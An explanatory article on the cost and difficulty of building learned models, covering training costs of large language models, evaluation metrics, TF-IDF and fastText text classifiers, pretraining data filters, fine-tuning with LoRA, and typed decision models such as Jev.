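# The falling cost and difficulty of building learned models

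## What goes into building a learned model

A learned model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from data. A programmer writes the general form of the program, with adjustable numbers called parameters. A training procedure then sets those numbers so that the program's outputs match a collection of examples. Spam filters, speech recognisers and the language models behind chatbots all work this way. A model may have a few thousand parameters or hundreds of billions, and building one can take an afternoon on a laptop or months on thousands of specialised processors.

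The older way to get such a program is to write the rules by hand. *CS 6120/CS4120*, a set of university lecture notes on language processing, gives the example of a spam rule that rejects a message if its sender is on a blacklist or if it contains both "dollars" and "have been selected". An expert who keeps refining such rules can reach high accuracy, but the rules are expensive to build and maintain. To build a learned classifier (a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories), people instead sort documents into the categories by hand, and a training procedure produces the classifier from those examples.

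### Sorting customer messages

Sorting mail is a common example of classification; *Logistic Regression and Text Classification* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) lists it with recognising a face and grading homework. Suppose a company wants to sort its incoming messages into urgent, normal and spam. Someone at the company reads about a thousand old messages and marks each with the right category, which is called its label.

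*Logistic Regression for Text Classification* (O'Connor, 2024) describes the simplest useful model, which keeps one number, called a weight, for each pairing of a word with a category. The word "outage" might have a high weight for urgent and a low one for spam. To classify a message, the program adds up the weights of its words for each category and picks the category with the highest total. With 10,000 distinct words and three categories, the model has 30,000 weights, or parameters.

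Training sets the weights, which can all start at zero. The program scores a labelled message, a formula (the loss) measures how far the scores are from the right label, and the program moves each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. It repeats this for every message and goes through the whole set many times. Language models are trained in the same way, but they have far more parameters and combine them in a more complex way. Their label is the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an existing text, so nobody has to write it.

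A model with 30,000 weights can also fit coincidences in its training data. If "Tuesday" happens to occur only in urgent messages in the pile, the word gets a large weight for urgent, and the model does better on the messages it trained on than on next week's. Builders therefore divide the labelled messages before training. They use the training set to fit the parameters and the validation set, also known as the development set, to choose between versions, such as how long to train and which words to keep. They use the test set only at the end, to compute the score they report. If they look at the test score, change the model and test again, they are using the test set as a second validation set, and the reported score will probably be too high.

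There is also the matter of which score. The textbook chapter *Naive Bayes and Sentiment Classification* has a worked set of results for exactly these three categories:

| The model's answer | Truly urgent | Truly normal | Truly spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 8 | 10 | 1 |
| Normal | 5 | 60 | 50 |
| Spam | 3 | 30 | 200 |

Accuracy is the share of right answers. The model got 268 of 367 right, or 73%, but a program that labeled everything "spam" would score 68%. The model also missed half of the 16 urgent messages.

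Macro-F1 is harder to inflate by favoring the most common category. Precision is the share of messages the model put in a category that belong there, and recall is the share of messages belonging in a category that the model put there. F1 combines the two for each category as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low unless both are high. For urgent messages, precision is 8 of 19 and recall is 8 of 16, so F1 is 0.46. F1 is 0.56 for normal messages and 0.83 for spam. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the three, 0.61, so the 16 urgent messages count as much as the 251 spam messages. The program that labels everything spam scores 0.27. A company that loses customers over missed emergencies might still prefer to track recall on urgent messages directly.

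### Three routes to a model

The company can train its model from scratch. This is trivial for the word-weight model, but a language model requires trillions of tokens of text.

Another option is to fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on examples of a single task. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a small example. The project took a small multilingual encoder (a network, already trained on text, that turns sentences into numbers), froze part of it, and trained the remaining 3.7 to 10.8 million parameters to sort phrases under three labels. Three complete attempts took 115, 70 and 95 minutes on two processor cores of a laptop.

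The company can instead tell a language model that someone else has trained what counts as urgent, and ask it to sort each message. This is called zero-shot classification when the model is given no labelled examples. The company doesn't have to train a model, but it still needs some labelled messages to check whether the answers are good.

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide by a company that builds and hosts open models, recommends trying these in the reverse order. It advises spending a few days building on a good existing model, and training a new one only if prompting, added tools and further training all fall short. The guide attributes many failed projects to a decision to train a model that nobody needed. It accepts some reasons for starting from scratch, including very specialised vocabulary, unusual hardware, and regulators who want to know exactly what went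 into the model. Even then, further training of an existing model on one trillion tokens costs less than training a new one on ten trillion.

Large models are trained in stages, and quoted prices often cover only one of them. Pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, teaches the model to predict a broad range of text without a particular task in view. Post-training is everything done afterwards to make the resulting base model useful, such as training on worked examples or by reward. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Chinese company DeepSeek did all three for the model in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour on one graphics processor), post-training took only 5,000, and DeepSeek distilled reasoning ability from its own R1 series. Distillation can save a lot of computing.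 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the older BERT model for 3% of the computing that BERT had needed, though BERT had to be trained first.

### The full bill

The cost of a learned model has six parts: data and labels, computing, engineers' time, failed runs, evaluation, and running the finished model.

Collecting data can take one employee a week of reading messages, or it can cost billions of dollars. Epoch AI puts data spending at OpenAI and Anthropic in the billions, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. The number of rows in a dataset is a poor guide to its value. *KinyaMed* expanded its training phrases into more rows, but only 150 of the phrases were distinct, which is why a laptop was enough.

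Computing is easy to price when a developer publishes its hours. DeepSeek's total of 2.788 million GPU-hours, at an assumed rent of $2 each, comes to $5.576 million. Otherwise outsiders have to work back from the number of arithmetic operations that training took. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

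Utilisation is the fraction of a processor's peak speed that training achieves. Outside estimates of training cost use a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per processor-hour. Those two ranges alone can make the highest estimate for a model nearly five times the lowest, so an outside estimate given to three significant figures is less precise than it looks.

Published prices rarely include engineers' time. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) did count research staff, but only for four models, because the method required a list of everyone who had contributed. On small projects, wages can exceed all other costs. The experiments in *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), which tested six language models at a guessing game, cost $363, plus about $68 for pilots and discarded runs. The total is less than the price of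 a day of a researcher's time at commercial rates.

Failed runs and trial experiments add to the cost of big projects. While building SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion parameters, Hugging Face ran over 100 ablations, small experiments that each change one thing. It also had to restart the main run after a trillion tokens because of a problem that had not shown up at small scale. Research projects have the same overhead. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to mix training data, includes an estimate for preliminary work and failed jobs alongside the cost of the experiments it reports.

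Evaluation used to add almost nothing to the cost of building a model, and sometimes still does. But hard tests are expensive, partly because models spend so long on attempts that fail. Running *AutoformBench* (2026), a test of advanced mathematics in the proof-checking language Lean, on nine models cost $125,606, and 62% of that went on failed attempts.

The cost of the last item, running the model, grows with use, while the builder pays for training once per model. Running a word-weight classifier costs almost nothing. Running a model is expensive for a company with many customers, though perhaps less so than one would guess. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, of which $2.38 billion went to serving customers.

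Most headline prices cover only the final training run. DeepSeek's is the best-known example, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states openly that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) object to giving a single dollar figure and report elapsed time instead. Their 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, or $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. This total is more complete than DeepSeek's because it includes crashes, repeated post-training runs and evaluation, but it still leaves out the work of finding the recipe, which the team did on smaller models.

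How much a model's headline price understates the cost of building it depends on which expenses that cost includes. For example, *The Cost of Training NLP Models* (2020) gave two prices for each model, one for a single run and one with tuning and repeats.

| Case | Narrow count | Wider count | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340-million-parameter model (*The Cost of Training NLP Models*) | $10,000 for one run | $200,000 with two configurations, ten runs each | 20 |
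| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 276,480 GPU-hours for the main run | 437,760 with ablations, restart and debugging | 1.6 |
| Data-mixing study (*LinMix*) | 34,000 GPU-hours reported | 51,000 with preliminary work and failed jobs | 1.5 |
| OpenAI in 2024 (Denain and Wu) | About $500 million on final runs of released models | About $5 billion on all research computing | 10 |

The ratio of 20 is a self-reported upper bound for a model small enough that repeating the run was affordable. For large models, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* estimates that development takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing in total as the final run alone. The ratio of 10 for OpenAI is higher, but it covers a whole company's research, including basic research and models that it never released, rather than the development of a single model. It also measures dollars rather than operations, and experiments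 cost more per operation than final runs because they leave processors idle more often.

### What "easier to build" can mean

People who say that models have become easier to build may mean that building one costs less money, takes less calendar time, or demands less skill. They may also be thinking of robustness, which here means whether a model built quickly and cheaply works as well as a slow, expensive one on inputs unlike those its builders tested.

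The four do not always rise and fall together. In the guessing-game study, the most expensive model to test cost $121 and finished in under 4 hours, while one that cost $70 took 25 hours. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* identifies time, not money, as the constraint that mattered. On skill, Hugging Face estimates in its guide that two or three people with enough computing power could now pre-train a model like Meta's Llama 3, whereas BLOOM, an open model begun after GPT-3 came out, took dozens of contributors a year. The two or three are presumably not beginners, since Hugging Face also says that people learn this work mostly by doing it. Money can also substitute for knowledge. Ettinger and colleagues ran each stage of post-training several times with different settings because they could not work out from theory which settings to use.

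Robustness is the easiest of the four to forget, because it isn't reflected in the price. The *KinyaMed* search took under five hours on a laptop, but the project published these figures without any accuracy results for the three models. They are excellent evidence about price but don't show whether the classifiers were safe to use. Even a good test score is limited evidence of robustness, since the test messages usually come from the same collection as the training messages. Epoch AI adds that developers can tune a model to do well on benchmarks in ways that do not carry over to real use.

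### Old capabilities and new ones

"The cost of building a model" can mean two different things. The cost of a fixed capability is the cost, at a given date, of reaching a stated score on a stated test, such as a macro-F1 of 0.61 on the company's messages. The cost of advancing the frontier, which is the set of most capable models in existence at a given date, is the cost of reaching a score that no model has reached before.

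Better methods can help lower the cost of a fixed capability while also helping to raise the cost of advancing the frontier. Epoch AI defines software progress as a fall in the computing needed for the same capability, and estimates that fall at several-fold a year, with wide uncertainty. If a laboratory can reproduce last year's model with a third of the computing, it can keep the savings, or spend the old budget or a bigger one on a model that last year's methods could not have produced at that price. The leading companies have mostly done the latter, and their spending has risen.

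Catch-up, reaching a capability that someone else has already shown, should cost less than getting there first. Denain and Wu's reasons are that followers can read the leaders' publications, hear rumours, train on the outputs of leading models, study how those models behave, or stop looking elsewhere because they know the capability is possible. If so, followers should need fewer experiments and put a larger share of their research computing into final runs. The evidence for this is thin. Final runs took 9.6% of research computing spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at the Chinese company MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, which is also Chinese. MiniMax fits the prediction but Z.ai hardly does, and MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its video models, for which the estimate is very rough.

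It is clearer that followers spend much less. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in a year as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI, and DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the computing for training. But a follower's costs are lower partly because they leave out earlier work, paid for by another company or by the follower itself in a separate project. DeepSeek-V3 got part of its reasoning ability from the R1 series, but the $5.576 million covers only V3's own training.

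## Building a text classifier with simple open-source tools

A company that wants to sort its messages into urgent, normal and spam can do so in a day or two with free software on a computer it already owns. The usual starting point is scikit-learn, a Python library of machine learning algorithms. The program is only about a dozen lines long, so most of the time is spent preparing the messages.

### Classes and labels

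Someone first has to define the classes in writing. A message might both report an outage and query an invoice, and if two people label such messages differently, the training data will contain contradictory examples. Published datasets also contain bad labels. For *Sentiment analysis is not solved! Assessing and probing sentiment classification*, Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal (2019) trained four classifiers on six collections of sentences labelled with classes such as positive, negative or neutral, then read the 1,113 test sentences that all four got wrong. About a quarter of these (277) had the wrong label. Another 185 expressed both a good and a bad opinion, which none of the classes really fits.

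Labeling, which is mostly a wage cost, is often the largest expense in building a small classifier because the computing is almost free. Suppose a reader takes 20 seconds per message and earns $25 an hour. Labeling a thousand messages then takes about five and a half hours and costs about $140, or $420 if three people read each one to settle disagreements. Legal or medical texts take longer and need better-paid readers.

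### Turning text into numbers

The simplest way to represent a text is as a bag of words, a list of how often each word occurs in it. This discards word order, so "The server is down, not the website" and "The website is down, not the server" have the same bag. To keep some of the order, builders also count n-grams, which are runs of n adjacent words. The two sentences have different bigrams (n = 2), since only the first contains "server is".

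Raw counts give too much influence to words that occur everywhere. TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, corrects for this by multiplying each count by

log(number of texts ÷ number of texts that contain the word).

If "outage" occurs in 10 of 1,000 messages, its multiplier is the natural logarithm of 100, or 4.6. If "the" occurs in 900 of them, its multiplier is 0.1, so one "outage" counts as much as 44 occurrences of "the". scikit-learn uses a slightly different formula and then rescales each text so that long messages don't get bigger numbers just for being long. The multipliers should come from the training messages alone. Shanto, Yadav and colleagues (2026) took this precaution in *From TF-IDF to Transformers*, a comparison of classifiers on film reviews, to keep information from the test set out of the model.

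Published recipes use different settings. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026), which classifies reports of software vulnerabilities, describes a baseline that uses single words and two-word sequences, drops any that occur in only one report, and keeps at most 50,000. It retains very common words because "not" and "without" can change what a report means. *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* (2026) uses sequences of up to three words, keeps 20,000 features, and removes common English words. Keeping common words looks safer for a company that has to tell "urgent" from "not urgent".

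### Fitting the weights and reading the errors

Logistic regression applies the word-weight model from the previous section to TF-IDF values and turns each class's total into a probability. It does this with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each total and divides each result by the sum of the results, so that the outputs are positive and add up to one. The loss for a message is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the right label, so it is 0.36 if that probability was 0.7 and 4.6 if it was 0.01.

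Training also adds a penalty for large weights, called regularisation, which makes a coincidental word like "Tuesday" less likely to get one. In scikit-learn, the setting C controls the penalty, and a smaller C makes it stronger. The vulnerability study tried values of 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 and kept the one that did best on the validation set. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) instead used cross-validation, which split the training data into five parts, trained on four, scored on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been used for scoring. It tried 25 candidate settings and chose a C of about 25. No single value works well for every task, but trying several takes little computing time.

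A model can reach a low average loss while doing poorly on a rare class, such as the urgent messages, which made up only 16 of the 367 in the previous section's results table. Both studies therefore tried class-balanced weights, which make each example count in inverse proportion to how common its class is. This usually catches more urgent messages but also produces more false alarms.

After testing, the builder should look at the individual errors as well as the score. Each weight belongs to a particular word or n-gram, so the builder can list the ones that pushed each missed urgent message toward the wrong label. From this list, the builder can sometimes tell that the training data lacks a certain kind of example or that a message was labeled incorrectly. A builder who plans to change the model based on its errors should read those on the validation messages instead of the test messages.

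### How fastText works

fastText is a free program that Facebook's AI research group released in 2016 for large collections of text and large numbers of classes. Joulin, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification*, describe the method. fastText gives each word a short list of numbers, its vector, and averages the vectors of all the words in a text. A linear classifier then scores the average. Training minimises

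loss = −(1/N) Σ yₙ log f(B A xₙ)

where N is the number of training texts and xₙ holds the word frequencies of text n, scaled to add up to one. A is the table of word vectors, so A xₙ is the average vector. B holds one row of weights per class, f is the softmax function, and yₙ picks out the right label. Training adjusts A and B together.

Here is a small example with invented numbers. Take the message "server down again" and vectors of length two:

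| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| server | (0.9, 0.3) |
| down | (1.8, −0.6) |
| again | (0.3, 0.9) |
| Average | (1.0, 0.2) |

Let the weights be (2.0, 0.0) for urgent, (0.5, 1.0) for normal and (−1.0, 0.5) for spam. Multiplying the average by each pair of weights and adding the products gives scores of 2.0, 0.7 and −0.9, which softmax converts to probabilities of 0.75, 0.21 and 0.04. If the message is urgent, the loss is −log 0.75, or 0.28, whereas it would be 3.2 if the message were spam. With the urgent label, one training step at the package's default learning rate of 0.1 moves the vector for "server" from (0.9, 0.3) to about (0.914, 0.292), slightly further toward urgent. The vectors for the other two words move by the same amount, and the class weights also change.

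The vectors are useful because classes share them. Joulin and colleagues tested fastText on predicting the tags of photographs from their titles and captions, with 297,141 distinct words and 312,116 tags. A plain linear classifier would need nearly 93 billion weights, one for each pair of word and tag. With vectors of length 200, fastText needs about 122 million, and what it learns about a word from one tag can help with another. For three classes there is no such benefit, because ten-number vectors for 10,000 words take 100,000 parameters, while the plain model needs only 30,000.

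fastText handles word order with n-grams too. Each bigram gets its own vector, which goes into the average with the rest. But 10,000 words can form 100 million bigrams, so fastText uses hashing: a fixed formula turns each bigram into a slot number, and bigrams that land in the same slot share a vector. Joulin and colleagues used 10 million slots for bigrams. The current package defaults to 2 million slots and vectors of length 100, which at four bytes per number still comes to 800 megabytes. The package can compress a finished model at a small cost in accuracy.

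When there are many classes, softmax becomes the slow part. It computes a score for each of the k classes, and each score takes h multiplications, where h is the vector length, so each text requires kh multiplications. Hierarchical softmax arranges the classes as the leaves of a binary tree, with common classes near the root. At each fork, the model computes the probability of going each way, and the probability of a class is the product of the probabilities along its path. Training on a text involves only the forks that lead to its label, roughly log₂ k of them, so it takes about h log₂ k multiplications. For 312,116 tags and h = 200, that is about 3,700 multiplications instead of 62 million.

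The tree also speeds up prediction. A node's probability is never higher than its parent's, so once the search has found a leaf with probability 0.4, it can skip every branch that has already fallen below that. Three classes are too few to make the tree worthwhile, and the package uses ordinary softmax by default.

### What fastText achieved in 2016

Joulin and colleagues tested fastText on eight datasets against three neural networks that read text letter by letter, and against older baselines, including TF-IDF over n-grams. The figures are percentages of test texts classified correctly.

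| Dataset | TF-IDF n-grams | fastText, bigrams | Best neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | 92.4 | 92.5 | 91.4 |
| Sogou (news topics) | 97.2 | 96.8 | 96.8 |
| DBpedia (types of subject) | 98.7 | 98.6 | 98.7 |
| Yelp, good or bad | 95.4 | 95.7 | 95.7 |
| Yelp, one to five stars | 54.8 | 63.9 | 64.7 |
| Yahoo Answers (topics) | 68.5 | 72.3 | 73.4 |
| Amazon, good or bad | 91.5 | 94.6 | 95.7 |
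| Amazon, one to five stars | 52.4 | 60.2 | 63.0 |

On AG News, fastText beat all three networks, which scored between 87.2% and 91.4%, but it beat TF-IDF with n-grams by only a tenth of a point. fastText lost to the best network on five of the eight datasets, by the largest margin on Amazon star ratings. The difference between three and four stars probably depends more on how a reviewer qualifies a complaint than on which words appear. TF-IDF with n-grams did worse than fastText on star ratings, and the weighting may have hurt, since plain word counts did better on Amazon, at 54.6%.

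fastText's speed was more remarkable than its accuracy. One epoch, a single pass through the training data, took 1 second on AG News with 20 threads of an ordinary processor, while the neural networks took between 24 minutes and 3 hours on a graphics processor. Joulin and colleagues accept that newer software could make some of these networks ten times faster, but fastText would still be several hundred times faster. On the photo tags, fastText's top prediction was right 46.1% of the time after less than 14 minutes of training, compared with 35.6% for the rival system, Tagspace, after five and a half hours.

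### A comparison from November 2026

None of those networks was pre-trained, so the results don't show whether simple classifiers are still worth building. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) tested TF-IDF with logistic regression against Laya, a pre-trained encoder with 421 million parameters that they had fine-tuned for classification. The TF-IDF classifiers scored 89.9% on 1,008 test items from six tasks, and Laya scored 84.2%.

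| Task | Test items | Training rows for TF-IDF | TF-IDF | Fine-tuned Laya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support tickets in JSON format | 58 | 233 | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Hardware failures | 82 | 544 | 87.8% | 96.3% |
| Twelve topics | 195 | 1,145 | 88.2% | 92.8% |
| Multilingual messages | 322 | 1,707 | 91.9% | 73.9% |
| Urgency | 78 | 148 | 91.0% | 88.5% |
| Human resources | 273 | 443 | 90.1% | 84.2% |

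Khan and Tiwari warn that the comparison was uneven. Each TF-IDF classifier trained on its own task, while a single Laya model trained on a general set of 2,818 rows and had to handle all six tasks. That set had 399 multilingual rows, compared with 1,707 for the TF-IDF classifier, and no human-resources rows. These two tasks make up more than half of the test items. On the other four, the result reverses, with Laya getting 381 of 413 items right and TF-IDF getting 364. The overall score is therefore weak evidence of how a Laya model trained on the same rows as TF-IDF would have done. The texts are also synthetic and were labelled by a language model, so a high score means agreement with that model on text that may be tidier than real messages.

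The TF-IDF classifiers were clearly smaller and faster than Laya. They took up 2.3 megabytes on average and needed 1.2 milliseconds per item on one processor thread, while Laya took up 804 megabytes and needed 132 milliseconds on eight threads. But a company with a new question has to label a new training set for TF-IDF, whereas it can ask Laya directly.

In other recent comparisons, fine-tuned models sometimes beat logistic regression and sometimes lost to it. On 50,000 film reviews, half of them used for testing, Shanto and colleagues got 88.9% from logistic regression and 93.0% from RoBERTa, a fine-tuned encoder. In *Baszta* (2026), a project to detect harmful text in Polish, a fine-tuned encoder scored 0.911 and logistic regression 0.868, averaged over the categories. But for matching descriptions of symptoms to diseases, *Is a 9B Decision Foundation Model Needed for Symptom-to-Disease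 Classification?* (2026) reports 3 errors in 240 for logistic regression and 11 for a fine-tuned model with 9 billion parameters. The descriptions were short and used distinctive words, which suits word counts.

### Choosing what language models read

Developers also use simple classifiers on a large scale to select training data for language models. Most text on the web is repetitive or useless, so they need to score billions of pages before pre-training. Ettinger and colleagues used one fastText model to find the English pages for Olmo 3. After removing duplicates, they ran two more over the remaining 9.7 billion documents, one to classify topic and one to rate quality. This divided the documents into 480 groups, by 24 topics and 20 levels of quality, which let the team drop the worst groups and repeat the best ones.

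The quality filter follows a design from the earlier DataComp-LM project. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes the examples used to train that filter. The positive examples were synthetic instructions with answers, and popular answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The negative examples were random web pages. A high score therefore means that a page resembles a good answer to a question, but the page may still be inaccurate or badly written. Such filters were still in use in October 2026, when *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) scored pages with ten fastText classifiers.

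Developers accept this crudeness because the tools are fast. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a paper on a Turkish encoder, compares two classifiers for filtering out gambling pages and advertising. A fine-tuned BERT model processed 96.5 documents a second, while fastText processed 8,880. At those rates, filtering a collection the size of Olmo 3's would take about three years with BERT and under two weeks with fastText.

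The same project shows how a shortage of labels can limit fastText. When trained on about 6,000 documents that a language model had graded from 0 to 5, fastText plateaued at about 54% accuracy, while BERT reached 70.7% on the same labels. The team then used BERT to make about 480,000 keep-or-discard decisions and trained a new fastText model on them. The new model agreed with BERT on 94.4% of documents that BERT had not seen before. Choosing between two labels is easier than choosing among six, so the rise from 54% overstates the gain, and the new model will have copied BERT's mistakes too. But people making the same decisions at 20 seconds each would have needed about 2,700 hours, which would have cost $67,000 at the wage assumed above.

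Labels from a language model have their own bias. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) asked people to grade 100 web pages using the same instructions as a language model. On average, people graded the pages 0.77 points lower than the model did, on a scale of about five, though the pages came from cases where the filter was easiest to mislead. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also describe BERT-sized filters as gradually replacing simpler ones like fastText.

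The fastText software is no longer maintained. Meta, Facebook's parent company, made the code repository read-only in March 2024, and Ecosyste.ms' *fastText*, a page of repository statistics, lists 555 open issues. PyPI's *fastText*, the package's page in the public index of Python software, still lists 0.9.3 as the newest release. The only prebuilt file is for Python 3.9 on recent Macs, so most users have to compile the program themselves. Predictions can also fail with version 2 of NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work, though a volunteer has published a copy of fastText with one line changed to fix this. Another outside program runs existing fastText models about six times faster, and its top predictions all match the original's in the benchmark on its PyPI page. People with existing fastText models can therefore keep using them, but scikit-learn is easier to start with.

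### Where word counts go wrong

A bag-of-words classifier handles negation badly. "Not urgent, whenever you have time" contains the word "urgent", and the classifier gives that word its full weight. The error table then shows a normal message in the urgent row, and the precision of the urgent class falls. Bigrams solve the problem if "not urgent" is common enough in the training messages, but they don't help with "this isn't in any way urgent". In the film-review study, using runs of up to three words raised accuracy by about 4 points over single words. The study's classifiers, including the pre-trained ones, still labelled "not without its advantage" as criticism. They got 16.8% of reviews with complicated negation wrong, compared with 7.9% of standard reviews.

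Barnes and colleagues have a possible explanation. In sentences with a negation, they found that the negation had no bearing on the opinion in 80% of those the classifiers got right, but in 25% of those they got wrong. Classifiers seem to mostly learn to ignore negation, which usually works.

Irony is harder to detect because the words are positive and there is no "not" nearby. In the film reviews, the error rate on sarcasm was 18.9%. *Using Structured Representation and Data* (2019), a study of customer-service conversations, describes a complaint that three kinds of classifier labeled as praise because it contained "Awesome". Errors like this accumulate in the positive row of the table. The study cites earlier work on user-written text in which about 89% of the texts classified as negative were negative, but only about 60% of those classified as positive were positive. Better software may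 not help much. *Sarcasm Detection on Reddit Using Classical Machine Learning and Feature Engineering* (2025) points out that even a person may be unsure whether a reply is sarcastic without seeing the comment it answers.

When a classifier does poorly on a rare class, recall for that class is low but overall accuracy barely changes. In the sentiment collections, strongly negative was the least common label, and all four classifiers missed 36% of those sentences. They all missed 12% of ordinary positive sentences, the most common kind.

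The number of labels a classifier needs depends on how distinctive the words are. In Khan and Tiwari's test, 148 training rows were enough for 91% on urgency, while 6,000 were too few for the Turkish filter. The usual sign of too few labels is a model that does much better on its training messages than on the validation set. Too few test labels also make the error table unreliable. The classifier that caught 8 of 16 urgent messages has a measured recall of 50%, but with so few cases its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 72%.

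### Errors per thousand texts

People often call classifiers like these fairly good. Converted to errors per thousand texts, the results come out as follows.

| Task | Simple classifier | Larger model in the same test |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms to diseases | 13 | 46 |
| AG News topics (fastText) | 75 | 86 |
| Khan and Tiwari's six tasks | 101 | 158 |
| Film reviews, good or bad | 111 | 70 |
| Amazon star ratings (fastText) | 398 | 370 |

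A "fairly good" classifier for sorting texts by topic or telling praise from criticism tends to make between 75 and 110 errors per thousand. That is fine for choosing web pages, where a few bad ones among billions do little harm. For the company's mail, it depends on which messages the classifier gets wrong. If urgent messages are as common as in the earlier results table, about 44 in every thousand, a classifier that makes 100 errors per thousand could miss all of them.

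## Starting from a pre-trained model: fine-tuning, prompting and typed decision models

A word-count classifier can only use words that occur in its training messages. If "outage" occurs in them but "offline" doesn't, the classifier ignores "offline". A pre-trained model has trained on a lot of general text, where the two words turn up in similar sentences, so a builder who starts from one usually needs fewer labeled messages. A pre-trained model also takes word order into account, which helps with phrases like "not urgent".

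The builder can fine-tune an encoder, fine-tune an open-weight language model with LoRA, prompt a large language model, or send questions to a typed decision model. Only the two fine-tuning options need labelled examples.

### Fine-tuning an encoder

An encoder such as BERT turns each token of a text, and a marker that the software puts at the start, into a vector that depends on the whole text. To make a classifier, the builder adds a classification layer, which computes a score for each class from the marker's vector, much as logistic regression does from word counts. With vectors of 768 numbers and three classes, the layer has 2,304 weights. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the new weights and the encoder's parameters together, in very small steps, so that the vectors of texts in different classes move apart.

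The training itself is short. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) fine-tuned three encoders on datasets of up to 560,000 examples. The encoders usually did best on the validation set after one pass through the data.

### Prompting a language model

To prompt a language model, the builder writes instructions that list the classes and sends them with each message. In few-shot prompting, the instructions also include some labelled examples. The model's parameters stay the same, and adding a class takes only another line of text. But the builder usually pays for the instructions and examples with every message.

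Language models generate text, which a program then has to convert into a label. Valdes Gonzalez prompted the models to output only a label and set the sampling temperature to zero, so that they always picked the most probable token. He also warns that a provider can change the model behind a service without the customer's agreement, and that many services don't return probabilities for setting thresholds.

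### LoRA

Fine-tuning all the parameters of a large language model takes a lot of memory, because the training program stores several extra numbers for each parameter it adjusts. LoRA leaves the original parameters alone and learns a small correction to them. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, with d rows and d columns, LoRA replaces it with

W + (α/r) B A

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. Training changes only A and B. The constant α controls the size of the correction, and r, the rank, is small. With d = 4,000 and r = 16, W has 16 million numbers, while A and B have 128,000 between them, or 0.8% as many. For classification, the prompt lists the options, and training raises the probability that the model gives to the right one. A variant called QLoRA saves more memory by storing the original parameters at only four bits each.

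### Typed decision models

*What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) defines a typed decision model as one that takes a text, a question and a set of options supplied by the caller, and returns a probability for each option after one pass through the network, without generating text. The best-known is Jev, from TypeSafe AI, which the former OpenAI researcher Diogo Almeida founded with Erik Gafni and Sasha Sheng. *What is Jev?* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the name refers to the economist William Stanley Jevons and the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently can increase how much of it is used.

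TypeSafe released Jev in early access on 15 September 2026. AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) describes a customer-support example in which Jev estimates whether a customer is asking for a refund, and ordinary code then checks whether the customer is eligible. Jev accepts three types of question: a Choice between up to 255 named options, a Score on a scale with 2 to 10 levels, and a yes/no question, which TypeSafe calls a Noul. One request can contain several questions about the same text. Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026) gives the list price as $0.042 per million input tokens, with no charge for output.

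TypeSafe has not published Jev's weights or training data, but open models with the same interface show how such a model can work. Ru-Jev, the model in *Label-Wording Augmentation in a Typed-Decision Encoder* (2026), is an encoder that reads the text with one option at a time and scores each pair. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. No score depends on the other options, so their order can't affect the answer, but the encoder must process 50 pairs for 50 options. Models that process all the options in one pass, such as Laya, need less computation for long lists but don't guarantee that the order has no effect.

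An ordinary language model can do the same job. The prompt lists the options as A, B, C and so on, and the program reads the probability that the model assigns to each letter as the next token. It then rescales these probabilities so that they add up to one. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) scores the options themselves instead of letters. With this method, an unmodified Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight language model with 4 billion parameters, got 188 of 231 questions right on a public test for decision models. A version of the same model fine-tuned for decisions scored slightly lower. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) also reports that open language models without further training perform about as well as Jev.

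Training a language model specifically for decisions can even make it worse at some tasks. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) compares an open decision model, Nimble-9B, with the language model it came from. The two differ only by a LoRA adapter, yet Nimble-9B scored 12 macro-F1 points lower on financial sentiment, mostly because it labelled neutral sentences as positive. It did slightly better than the original on one set of requests to a digital assistant. Much of what a typed decision model can do therefore seems to come from the underlying language model, while the decision training adds a cheap and convenient way to use it.

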